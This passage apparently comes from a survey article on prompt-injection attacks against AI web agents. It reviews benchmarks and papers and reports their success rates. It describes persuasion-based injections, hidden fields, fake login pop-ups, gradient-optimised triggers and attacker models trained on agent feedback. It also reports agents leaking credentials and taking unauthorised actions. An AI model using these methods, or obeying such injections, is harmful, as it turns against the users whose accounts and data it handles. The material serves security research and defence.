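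In the same study, the researchers found some evidence that claims of authority have an effect of their own. When they removed words such as "official" and "bank" from the pages that falsely claimed a trusted sender, attack success fell by 14.3% on average.

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, measured the effect of an appeal to consistency. Two agents exchanged messages without a browser, and the target ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B. After the target had agreed to help with a limited piece of work, the other agent pressed for a step that the user had not authorised. The target requested the unauthorised action in 43.3% of cases when the message did not mention the agreement, and in 96.7% when the message cited it as a reason to comply. The agreement and the user's permissions were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the appeal.

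### TRAP

The largest test of persuasion on web agents is *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, published at the ICML conference in 2026. It uses copies of six sites: Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash (food delivery) and Upwork (freelance work). Each site has three everyday user tasks, such as finding the details of a calendar event. The researchers paired each of the 18 tasks with 35 injections, making 630 combinations.

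The 35 injections combine seven principles of human persuasion with five techniques for manipulating language models. The principles, which come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, are authority, reciprocity, scarcity, liking, social proof (others have done it), consistency and unity (a shared identity). The techniques are a fixed suffix, a fake chain of reasoning, a series of examples for the model to continue, role-play, and a command to ignore earlier instructions. Each injection replaces the contents of a field that users of the site can edit, such as an event's location, and contains a button or a link. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link and lands on the attacker's site.

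Six models each attempted all 630 combinations once. The attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%.

| Model | User's tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 was the most capable model and the hardest to attack. Llama's low rate is less impressive because it could complete only about a fifth of the tasks. Counting one click as a success is lenient, since it is closer to intermediate than to end-to-end success. The researchers chose this measure because an attacker who has brought the agent to their own site controls everything it reads there, and because a single click makes clear whether the agent refused or failed.

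The success rates below are calculated from the published counts, with 540 runs for each principle. Social proof succeeded in 31.9% of its runs, consistency in 31.5%, authority and scarcity in 24.1% each, and unity in 18.3%. Success rates varied more by technique. The fixed suffix succeeded in 30.7% of runs, the fake reasoning and the series of examples in 29.9% each, and role-play in 20.4%. The plain command to ignore earlier instructions again did worst, at 14.6%, even with a persuasive appeal beside it. Authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while social proof and consistency worked best on GPT-5.

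The type of clickable element mattered more than any appeal. Of the 948 successes, 735 came from buttons and 213 from links. Because buttons and links appeared with different tasks, the researchers also ran 35 matched pairs on the Gmail copy. In these pairs, buttons succeeded in 46% of cases with both Claude and GPT-OSS-120B and 66% with Gemini, while links succeeded in 6% to 9%.

Placement had an equally strong effect. On the LinkedIn copy, the user asked the agent where a candidate was allowed to work, which candidates state in the "About" section of their profiles. An injection in that section succeeded in 52% of runs with three open models, and in 59% when the user told the agent to look there. The same kinds of text in a random feed post succeeded in 4% of runs without that instruction and 1% with it. An attacker therefore does best to place an injection where the agent expects to find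 its answer, though normally only the candidate can edit the "About" section.

The researchers also measured transfer, meaning whether an attack that worked on one model also worked on another. Of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5, 88.8% also succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of the 273 that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 also succeeded against GPT-5. The same 71 injections succeeded against both models, so the gap between the percentages mostly reflects the larger number that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1. It is more informative to compare the 88.8% with the 43% of all injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, which shows that an attack that succeeds against the strongest model is much more likely than average to succeed against a weaker one.

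### Texts that present the attacker's goal as part of the task

*Mind the Web* introduced the term "task-aligned injection" for text that looks like helpful guidance for the user's task. For example, a comment on a travel page might suggest that a better summary requires visiting another site. The attacker could only post comments or place advertisements. The study demonstrated nine kinds of harm on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and reported success rates of 80% to 100%. These rates came largely from demonstrations on one test site, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

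Vague requests seem to help the attacker. Operator posted an embarrassing comment after the user asked for a summary and told it to handle the work "end-to-end". When the user left out that phrase, it was much harder to make Operator post anything without asking first.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested Browser Use agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The attacker controlled only a short note describing an unfinished step in the work, placed on one page. In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of the page, and the agent approved a third party's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding set-up tasks, and it registered an attacker's address to receive billing data. The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence, and in none of the 92 runs with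 a harmless note in the same place.

Such notes may not always work, even though they succeeded every time in two scenarios. Hossen's test server required no login or further confirmation, and a real service might. But the agents did not approve access on their own in the clean runs, and the note never told them to disregard the user.

In TRAP, small edits that tied the injected text more closely to the agent's task raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The edits replaced general phrases with specific ones, such as a reference to the event's details, and changed at most a fifth of the text. Results varied by model. On the food-delivery task, the rate rose from zero to 31.4% for Gemini but fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1. The original rates on both tasks were far below the benchmark's average of 25%, so texts that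 already work well may gain less.

### Fake fields, pop-ups and advertisements

An attacker has less persuading to do if a fake page element resembles one the agent has to use anyway. In *EIA* (environmental injection attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added form fields to saved copies of real websites to collect personal data. They attacked SeeAct, an agent that decides what to do from a screenshot and then uses the HTML to choose the page element. They ran it with GPT-4V and two open Llava models on 177 steps that required entering personal data.

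The fake fields were invisible on the screen but present in the HTML, and some imitated the real field. An attack succeeded if the agent typed the correct data into the fake field. The highest success rate was 70%, for GPT-4V with an imitation placed just above the real field. Averaged over eight positions on the page, the imitations succeeded in 38% of steps with GPT-4V and 5% with the smaller Llava model. That Llava model handled only 10% of the steps correctly without an attack, so its low rate doesn't show that it resists attacks better.

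Liao and colleagues also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might reveal a whole travel plan. This never worked with invisible fields, because SeeAct uses the screenshot to decide what to type. When the researchers made the fields faintly visible, GPT-4V leaked the request in up to 16% of steps.

The pop-up study tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on VisualWebArena and OSWorld. By default, each pop-up summarised the user's request and indicated where to click. Zhang and colleagues counted steps rather than tasks, and agents clicked on the pop-ups in 86% of steps on average. The software ignored each click and showed the pop-up again when there was room, so one susceptible agent could add many successes to the total. The text made the difference, since agents clicked on blank pop-ups in at most 3.7% of steps.

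Wang, Wang and colleagues object that both studies assume more control than a real attacker is likely to have. The pop-up attacker knows the user's request and can put content anywhere on the screen. The researchers added the pop-ups to what the agent observed, not to the page itself. The EIA attacker can edit the site's HTML and add scripts.

This objection applies strongly to the pop-ups. When Zhang and colleagues used a language model to guess the user's request from the screen, the attack success rate fell by an average of 61% in relative terms. With GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, it fell from 62.1% to 8.0%.

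Like Xu and colleagues, Liao and colleagues argue that such changes could come in through a site's own developers, but they acknowledge that an attacker with this much control could use an ordinary malicious script to steal data typed into the genuine fields. Only the theft of the full request depends on the agent, and it succeeded at most 16% of the time. The 70% figure therefore shows how easily the agent confused two fields, rather than a new ability to steal data.

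The attacker in *AdInject* can only buy an advertisement made of text, images and links, and knows neither the agent nor the user's request. Agents still clicked the advertisement in 31.5% to 94.0% of VisualWebArena tests, depending on the model and the form in which it received the page. On browser tasks from OSWorld, GPT-4o clicked in 78.2% to 96.2% of tests, and UI-TARS, a model designed to operate computers, clicked in 21.6% and 24.4%. The attacker did not need to know the request because the advertisement claims that a click is needed, which fits almost any task.

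An advertisement's size affected its success rate more than its position did. With GPT-4o, a pop-up advertisement that covered 8% of the screen succeeded in 94.0% of tests, and one that covered 4% succeeded in 38.0%. Banners succeeded in 77.3% of tests and sidebar advertisements in 81.0%. Wang, Wang and colleagues delivered all of them through a mock advertising server, so it is unknown whether a real advertising platform would have accepted them. Clicking on an advertisement does no harm by itself, and in most configurations the agents completed about as many of the user's tasks as they did without the attack.

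### Goals close to the user's task

The studies so far mostly changed how an attacker asks. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, changed what the attacker asks for. They call a goal "near-target" if the result resembles a correct answer but contains an incorrect or harmful change. If $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a correct result for task $\tau$, $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is the set of incorrect or harmful results, and $d_\tau$ measures how much two results differ, the near targets are

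$$\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{near}} = \{\, y \in \mathcal{D}_\tau : d_\tau(y, y_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. If the user wants kettle A, buying kettle B is a near target, and changing the password of the user's account is a distant one. In practice, Gong and colleagues did not calculate the distance. They gave a language model the user's request and a correct result, and had it propose altered results along with instructions that ask for them.

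The tests covered seven recent models on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, for example to make a bank transfer, rather than operate a browser. Injections with the benchmark's own fixed goals succeeded in 0% to 2.2% of single attempts. Injections aimed at near-target wrong answers succeeded in 3.4% to 16.4%, and those aimed at near-target harmful answers in 1.4% to 5.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 0.8% with fixed goals to 13.7% with near-target wrong answers. The gap remained in Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained against prompt injection. On tasks such as answering questions about a document, it followed at least one of three fixed-goal injections in 3.2% of cases and at least one of three near-target wrong-answer injections in 36.7%.

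Models have likely learned to reject requests that abandon the user's task, but a near-target request doesn't abandon it. A web agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page because, as Liao and colleagues point out, it needs instructions such as labels and help texts to use the site. Hossen found a similar weakness in a browser. When the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong one in all 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 never did.

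The AgentDojo rates are not strictly comparable, because a near-target attack counts as successful once the agent makes the specified tool call, while a fixed-goal attack counts only if the environment's state shows that the goal was reached. Gong and colleagues also stress that they compared different goals and did not show that any particular goal becomes easier to reach. In two of their banking examples, the agent schedules a payment of 51 instead of 50 or schedules the right payment a day late. Neither result helps an attacker who wants the user's password. Near-target attacks are more useful to the seller of kettle B, because buying B is already close to what the user asked for.

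## Text optimised with gradients

An attacker with a copy of the model can have a computer search for injection text instead of guessing what will sway the model. The search scores each candidate by how likely it makes the output the attacker wants. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They designed it for jailbreaking, in which users try to make a chatbot break its developer's rules. Other researchers later tried it on agents, with much less success against closed models.

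### How GCG works

Let $x$ be the model's ordinary input, $s$ a short added text and $y^*$ the output the attacker wants. GCG looks for the $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x, s)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model produces $y^*$, token by token. If the model gives $y^*$ a 1% chance, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1. For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues set $y^*$ to just the opening words of a compliant answer, because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

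The search is difficult because text is made of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every option is too slow. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are a million possible single swaps, and each would require a run of the model. Gradients make it possible to estimate how every swap would change the loss in one calculation. The estimates are rough because they treat a jump from one token to another as a tiny step, so GCG uses them only to pick promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of these, keeps the best one and repeats.

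An older method, AutoPrompt, used gradients in almost the same way but chose in advance which position to change. GCG considers all positions at once, which worked surprisingly better. When the goal was to make a model output an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases on the open model Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, so GCG is a white-box attack. Its output is typically a string of unrelated word fragments and punctuation because the loss depends only on what the model does next, not on grammar or meaning. However, Hofer and colleagues found one successful text with a fragment that resembled a command to send an email. A person would probably notice a typical GCG string in a product review, and a filter for improbable word sequences might too.

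Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. In the jailbreak tests of *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG worked in 77% of cases on a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama-3-8B, even though the researchers optimised the text directly on each model.

### What changes when the target is an action

A jailbreak can succeed with any answer that complies, but an agent's action must also follow the syntax of its software and name the right element or recipient. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, argue that jailbreak methods therefore adapt poorly to prompt injection, because making a model more compliant does not necessarily make it produce the correct call. Optimising for the exact call is also difficult, because the call is long and one wrong character can break it. Hofer and colleagues instead optimised for a sentence in which the agent announces the action.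 This worked better in a small comparison, although the agent still has to produce the right call by itself.

The text around the injection also varies with the user's request, the rest of the page and the agent's earlier actions. A universal attack therefore uses one text $s$ for many contexts and minimises the total loss:

$$\min_{s} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y^{*} \mid a_i, s, b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is everything in the model's input before the injected text in context $i$, and $b_i$ is everything after it. The attacker hopes that a text that works in all $n$ contexts will also work in new ones.

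The text must also still work after the agent's software and the model's tokeniser have processed it. The software may turn HTML into an accessibility tree, and the tokeniser then splits the result into tokens. Hofer and colleagues point out that, when the string is part of the full input, the tokeniser can split it into different tokens from the ones GCG chose. A readable sentence will usually keep its meaning after such a small change, but a string that depends on particular tokens may stop working.

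The greatest obstacle is that the model weights of most commercial agents are secret, so an attacker has to optimise the text on an open model and hope that it also works on the agent's model.

### Transfer to closed models

In early work, Zou and colleagues optimised several suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial chatbots. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The best single suffix worked for 47.4% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because the developers of Vicuna, one of the source models, had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs.

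*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that GCG texts transfer reliably. In its experiments, they did not transfer to models trained on human preferences, such as Llama-2 and Gemma, or even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. The paper claimed only that GCG does not consistently find transferable texts, not that none exist.

In their experiments on AdvAgent, an attack that learns from an agent's responses, Xu and colleagues also tested GCG for comparison. They used it to optimise texts on LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that reads text and images, and then tried the texts on SeeAct web agents. The texts succeeded in 0.0% of cases with both GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5, across finance, medical, housing and cooking tasks. The same agents were easier to attack with an older set of hand-written injections, which succeeded in an average of 45.4% of cases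 with GPT-4V and 25.0% with Gemini.

This zero may understate how well GCG can work. Xu and colleagues counted only exact matches with the target action, so texts that merely confused the agent counted as failures. They also used only one source model, and they had little reason to tune GCG well because it was a baseline for their own method.

A later test by Hofer and colleagues supports this and gives more detail. They optimised texts on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for AgentDojo's tool-using agents. They then kept the texts that had worked at least once and ran them unchanged on seven other models.

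| Target model | Text made for one task | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Model family seems to matter more than size. The attacks succeeded in about a quarter of cases on Qwen3-235B, which is almost sixty times as large as the source model. But the Llama-2 result shows that attacks do not always transfer within a family. Hofer and colleagues note that optimising on several source models at once might improve transfer between families, but they did not test this.

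### Universal triggers with access to the weights

GCG does much better when the attacker has the agent's own backbone model. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) attacked an agent that ran Llama-3.1-8B in the open-source framework BrowserGym and read pages as accessibility trees. They call an optimised text a trigger, and one that works in many contexts a universal trigger.

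Each of five real websites had its own trigger, optimised on 25 user requests and tested on 200 others. The attacker's goals included clicking on an advertisement and closing the browser tab. An attack succeeded if the agent's response called the intended browser function, and the success rate was at least 83% on every site. An attacker who knows the page and the model therefore doesn't need to know the user's request. But each attack was tested on a single action on a known page, which gives little evidence about whether an agent would complete a longer attack.

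Triggers were harder to transfer to new pages. Johnson and colleagues also optimised a trigger on eight login pages to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider. On eleven new login pages, the agent leaked both on three and at least one of them on six. The researchers assumed that a malicious browser extension had added the trigger to each page. As with EIA's fake form fields, an attacker with that much access hardly needs the agent, so the experiment is better evidence of how triggers generalise than of a new danger to users.

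The triggers failed more often when the user's request allowed only one obvious action, such as clicking on the site's logo. They also failed when the model explained its reasoning before acting. This suggests that agents that reason first might be somewhat harder to attack with such triggers, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more resistant than the ordinary one.

These triggers also failed to transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-2-7B and a Mistral model. Johnson and colleagues add that a trigger depends on the framework's names for actions, so an agent would be much harder to attack if its developer kept the model secret and regularly changed those names.

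### GCG against a language model that writes the attack

Gradients may not be the best tool even on an open model, where an attacker can use them. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which also began as a jailbreak method. In TAP, one language model writes several injections, the target agent responds to them, and another language model scores the responses. The search then continues from the highest-scoring injections. TAP needs only the agent's responses, not weights or gradients.

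The comparison covered 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with texts made for one task and 24.1% with universal texts. TAP reached 44.6% and 45.2%, respectively. A plain instruction reached 11.2%, according to Chen and colleagues' figures for the same test, and surrounding it with random characters lowered the rate to 9.7%, so the effect of GCG's strings did not come merely from the presence of gibberish. On Gemma3-4B, another small open model, GCG raised the rate from 6.7% to 20.2%. Hofer and colleagues could not run TAP on Gemma for technical reasons.

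TAP also achieved the success rate of about 5% on GPT-5 mentioned earlier, while GCG texts transferred from open models succeeded against GPT-5 in less than 1% of attempts. TAP's successful texts looked like ordinary document content or presented the harmful action as a condition for finishing the user's task. The same approach worked best in the hand-written attacks of the previous section.

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether GCG's gradients help, by replacing its gradient-based choice of swaps with a random choice and leaving everything else the same. On two of AgentDojo's four domains, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts on Qwen3-4B and the gradient version in about 25%. This suggests that the gradient's estimates were too poor to help much. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to an irregular loss, in which a good swap is hard to predict from small changes. An attacker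 may still do better with access to the model, since both versions used the model's own probabilities to score each candidate.

TAP was also faster than GCG. One run for a single task took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG, and a run for a universal text took 2.4 hours, compared with 21.9.

But TAP's lead depends heavily on the model that writes the attacks, which was GPT-5 for the figures above. With the weaker GPT-5-mini, universal TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's rate. GCG also matched or beat TAP with universal texts in the email, calendar and file domain. A strong language model is probably better than GCG at finding injections, at least within this study's computing budget. The gap could be a different size for agents that browse.

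### Optimised and plain injections in long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, compared GCG with hand-written injections in long documents. The model had to review a scientific paper, screen a CV, summarise an email thread or review a change to some code. The attacker wanted, for example, a high score for the paper or a link of their choice in the email summary. The GCG texts were either made for one document or reusable across documents. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 synthetic documents for each task:

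| Task | No attack | Older hand-written tricks, combined | False claim of authority | Reusable GCG text | GCG text for one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 0% | 25% | 70% | 71% | 81% |
| Code review | 13% | 33% | 87% | 87% | 92% |

The "no attack" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway. On the last two tasks, the optimised attacks beat the older hand-written tricks, but the false claim of authority practically tied with the reusable GCG text. The GCG texts made for one document beat the false claim of authority by 11 and 5 points, but with 100 documents per task, the confidence intervals overlap. These results only partly support the conclusion of Liu, Jia and colleagues that optimised attacks are strictly stronger than hand-written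 ones. Elsewhere, their paper reports success rates of 97% and 94% for the false claim of authority on these tasks without a defence, which would put it ahead of GCG.

On the first two tasks, every attack succeeded every time, so optimisation could not help. The hand-written text also had the advantage of working on closed models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack. Web agents also read long pages, but they usually have to take several actions, which the benchmark does not test.

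### Where gradient methods still matter

The clearest remaining use of gradient-optimised text is against agents built on open models. An attacker can download the weights the developer used and test texts for as long as they like without sending the agent any suspicious requests. The Qwen results suggest that some of these texts may also work on larger models in the same family.

GCG is also no longer the best optimiser. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new algorithms for choosing tokens, and the researchers tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the open model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 82% for the strongest tuned version of an existing method. The agents had developed them on other models and for a different objective. GCG's modest results on AgentDojo are therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker who has the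 model's weights can do, although forcing a chosen output is easier than steering an agent through a task.

Developers could train models on such attacks to make them more robust. According to *SecPO* (2026), this is rarely practical because finding effective tokens is much harder than finding effective pixel changes in an image, so producing enough attacks for training takes too long. Testing a finished defence requires far fewer, but many researchers don't use optimised attacks for that either. Of the 37 attack papers that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed, 14 used some form of optimisation and six used gradients, while tests of defences relied mainly on fixed, hand-written templates.

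## Attacks that learn from the agent's responses

An attacker who can run the target agent can improve an injection without access to the model's weights. The attacker puts a candidate text on a copy of the page, lets the agent work on it, records what happened and uses the record to write the next candidate. TAP, which mostly did better than GCG in the comparison above, is one such method. If $z_k$ is the $k$-th candidate and $o_k$ is what the attacker observed when the agent read it, the next candidate is

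$$z_{k+1} \sim A(\,\cdot \mid z_1, o_1, \dots, z_k, o_k)$$

where $A$ is the attacker's way of writing new texts, usually a language model. The observation $o_k$ may be a bare success or failure, or a full log of the agent's actions and written reasoning. In some methods the attacking model just rereads the record. In others, researchers train it on the record, so the lessons end up in its weights.

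In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let an attacking model query one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models a limited number of times. The attacks succeeded more often when the attacking model could see the results of its earlier queries than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker had to make a model break its developer's instructions in a conversation, so the size of the effect may differ for web agents.

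### Training on successes and failures

AdvAgent (Xu et al., released in 2024 and published at ICML 2025) was an early attack of this kind on web agents. It targeted SeeAct, running on saved copies of real web pages. Each case is a single step, such as typing the name of a share into a search field. The attacker wants the agent to perform the same operation on the same field with a different value, so that a user who asked for Microsoft shares gets Nvidia shares. The injected text is in HTML that the browser does not display.

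To collect examples, the researchers had GPT-4 write several injections for each training task. They ran the agent on all of them and sorted the texts into those that worked and those that failed. They then trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to write injections for a given page. In the first stage, it learned to imitate the successful texts by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_1(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_h \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(q_i^{+} \mid h)$$

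where $h$ is the page, $q_i^{+}$ is a successful injection and $\pi_\theta(q \mid h)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes $q$ for that page. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the better text is an injection that worked and the worse text, $q^{-}$, is one that failed:

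$$\mathcal{L}_2(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q^{+} \mid h)}{\pi_1(q^{+} \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q^{-} \mid h)}{\pi_1(q^{-} \mid h)} \right)$$

Here, $\pi_1$ is the model after the first stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from $\pi_1$. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write the text that worked, relative to the text that failed.

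A model needs examples of failed injections as well as successful ones to learn which words matter, because small differences in wording can decide the outcome. Xu and colleagues show pairs of injections in which changing or adding one word turned a failure into a success.

On the test tasks, AdvAgent succeeded in an average of 97.5% of cases with GPT-4V as the agent's backbone model and 99.8% with Gemini 1.5. With GPT-4V, the first stage alone reached 69.5%, not much better than the 64.3% for a comparison method in which GPT-4 wrote the injections without feedback from the agent. Most of AdvAgent's lead over that method therefore seems to come from the second stage, although the two methods also used different models to write the injections.

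The attacks depended heavily on the model they were made for. Xu and colleagues took 100 injections that had worked with GPT-4V and tried them unchanged with Gemini 1.5. Only 18% worked, nearly all of them in one of the four domains. Other changes reduced success less when GPT-4V remained the backbone model. Successful injections still worked 98.5% of the time when the researchers replaced the attacker's chosen value with another, and 97.0% of the time when they moved the text to a different hidden attribute. Placing the text before the relevant page element instead of after it lowered the rate to 71.0%.

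Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5, and the test also made it easy for the attacker to succeed. An attack succeeded if a single action by the agent exactly matched the one the attacker wanted, on a page that could not change in response. The agent had already reached the right field, the attacker had placed the text next to it, and the agent did not have to complete a purchase. Xu and colleagues say they measured single steps because agents at the time rarely finished whole tasks.

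### Searching for the place as well as the text

*MUZZLE*, by researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, tests whole tasks on working websites. The attacker can post as an ordinary user but cannot alter the site itself. MUZZLE also searches for a good place to put the injected text, whereas AdvAgent uses a position fixed in advance.

The search has three phases:

1. The software runs the agent on the user's task without an attack and logs what it reads. A language model then ranks the places on its route where an attacker could write. The agent also carries out the attacker's goal as an open request, which shows the steps it requires.
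2. Another language model writes an injection for the highest-ranked place. It revises the text by testing it on the backbone model alone, with the context that the agent would have at that moment.
3. The complete agent works on the altered site. If the attack fails, a model that acts as judge looks for the reason in the log. If the agent read the text and ignored it, the attacking model rewrites it. If the agent never saw the text, the search moves to the next place.

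The researchers tested two agents, Browser Use and Agent-E, on a site for software projects, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. The attacker's goals included deleting an account, removing a competitor's listing and stealing the user's password. Each combination of agent, model and goal had five runs, and a run could include several rounds of revision. *MUZZLE* reports 44 distinct completed attacks, which are the successful runs out of 100:

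| Agent and model | Where the attack began | Runs | Agent diverted | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Software site, forum and marketplace | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Software site | 15 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed every attack they started. On the same forum, GPT-4o started 12 and completed 7, because it often went back to the user's task halfway through, especially when the next step was irreversible. The agent's software seems to matter too. On the software site, Agent-E completed 7 of the 9 attacks it started, while Browser Use with the same model completed 3 of 11. Agent-E has one component that plans and another that operates the browser. The planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect that the other component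 is following the attacker's instructions. This explanation is plausible but far from proven, since each agent had only 15 runs.

In 55 runs with GPT-4o and Browser Use, the first full attempt diverted the agent 40 times and completed the attack 9 times. Later rounds of revision raised the number of diversions only to 43 but doubled the number of completed attacks to 18. The first attempt was already adapted, since the second phase had tested the text on the backbone model. Revision helped most with long attacks. In one, an agent that was browsing the marketplace had to open the separate database tool, log in with stored credentials and delete a table. None of the five runs achieved this before the third attempt, but two eventually did.

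A small experiment suggests that MUZZLE's attacks depended on both the placement and the wording of the injected text. With revision between rounds switched off, MUZZLE's text in the place it had selected led to two completed attacks in five runs. A WASP template in the same place diverted no agent, and neither did MUZZLE's text in a random or fixed place. The fixed place was an issue title, which was too short to hold the text.

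The 86.7% success rate quoted earlier for MUZZLE, against 20% for WASP's texts, comes from a different test that used only goals where MUZZLE had already found a working attack. The researchers ran each attack ten times, and most attempts succeeded. Finding an attack in the first place was less likely, and MUZZLE did so in 18 of 55 runs against Browser Use with GPT-4o. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against prompt injection, and by late 2026 their models were no longer the leading ones.

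### Learning from stand-ins for the target

Both attacks described so far require running the target agent or its model. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls the entire page but knows neither the agent nor the user's task. The attacker clones a real website and adds a pop-up that presents login as required to continue. The pop-up leads to a fake login page that asks for personal information.

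The attacker still learns from responses, but gets them from two stand-in models and doesn't use the real agent until the final test. A language model reads the cloned page, guesses what people might use it for and writes candidate texts for the pop-up. Each stand-in is then given an invented task and outputs the next action it would take on the page. One of them is also reminded to be wary of suspicious instructions. If both choose to log in, the attacker keeps the text. Otherwise the language model combines, shortens or rewords the most promising failed texts.

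Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 80 cloned pages with 1,175 ordinary user tasks. They gave the agents invented personal data and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked through to the fake login page and typed in some of this data. They ran Browser Use with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents went to the login page in 93% of cases and gave away data in 86%. They also tested GPT-4o in three agents with quite different designs: Browser Use, Skyvern and LiteWebAgent. The average success rate there was 79%, ranging from 68% to 89%.

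The rates of diversion and completion were much closer here than in WASP, probably because filling in a login form is a short, familiar job for agents. Gemini and Claude were the most likely to finish the form once they had started, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek more often left it incomplete or returned to the user's task. Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent's persistence can make such an attack more effective.

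They also measured repeated exposure by running three tasks three times each on every page. With all four models in Browser Use, each of the 80 pages obtained data at least once in nine attempts. A phishing site with many visitors would therefore hardly need text that works every time.

GPT-4o wrote the texts and also served as the stand-ins, yet the attack worked at least as well on Gemini and Claude. AdvAgent's transfer rate was only 18%, but it needed the agent to replace one value with another against the user's explicit request, whereas this attack used a login request, which is common on real websites. A plain login pop-up might also have fooled many agents, so the high success rates do not by themselves show how much the search contributed. The attacker also has far more control than someone who writes a comment, although no more than any operator of a phishing site.

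### Up to 64 attempts

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest test of adapted injections on recent models. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Their benchmark is built mostly from injections found on live websites. Their adaptive attack, BrowseSafe-Adapt, revises an injection from the benchmark for a particular target.

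Each case has a page, a user task and an attacker's goal, and runs in a sandbox with tools, files, messages and invented private data. A checker with fixed criteria examines the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox or both. If the attack fails, the checker lists the missing parts of the goal. One language model then analyzes the agent's run to explain the failure, and another revises the injection. The revision can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox then resets for the next attempt.

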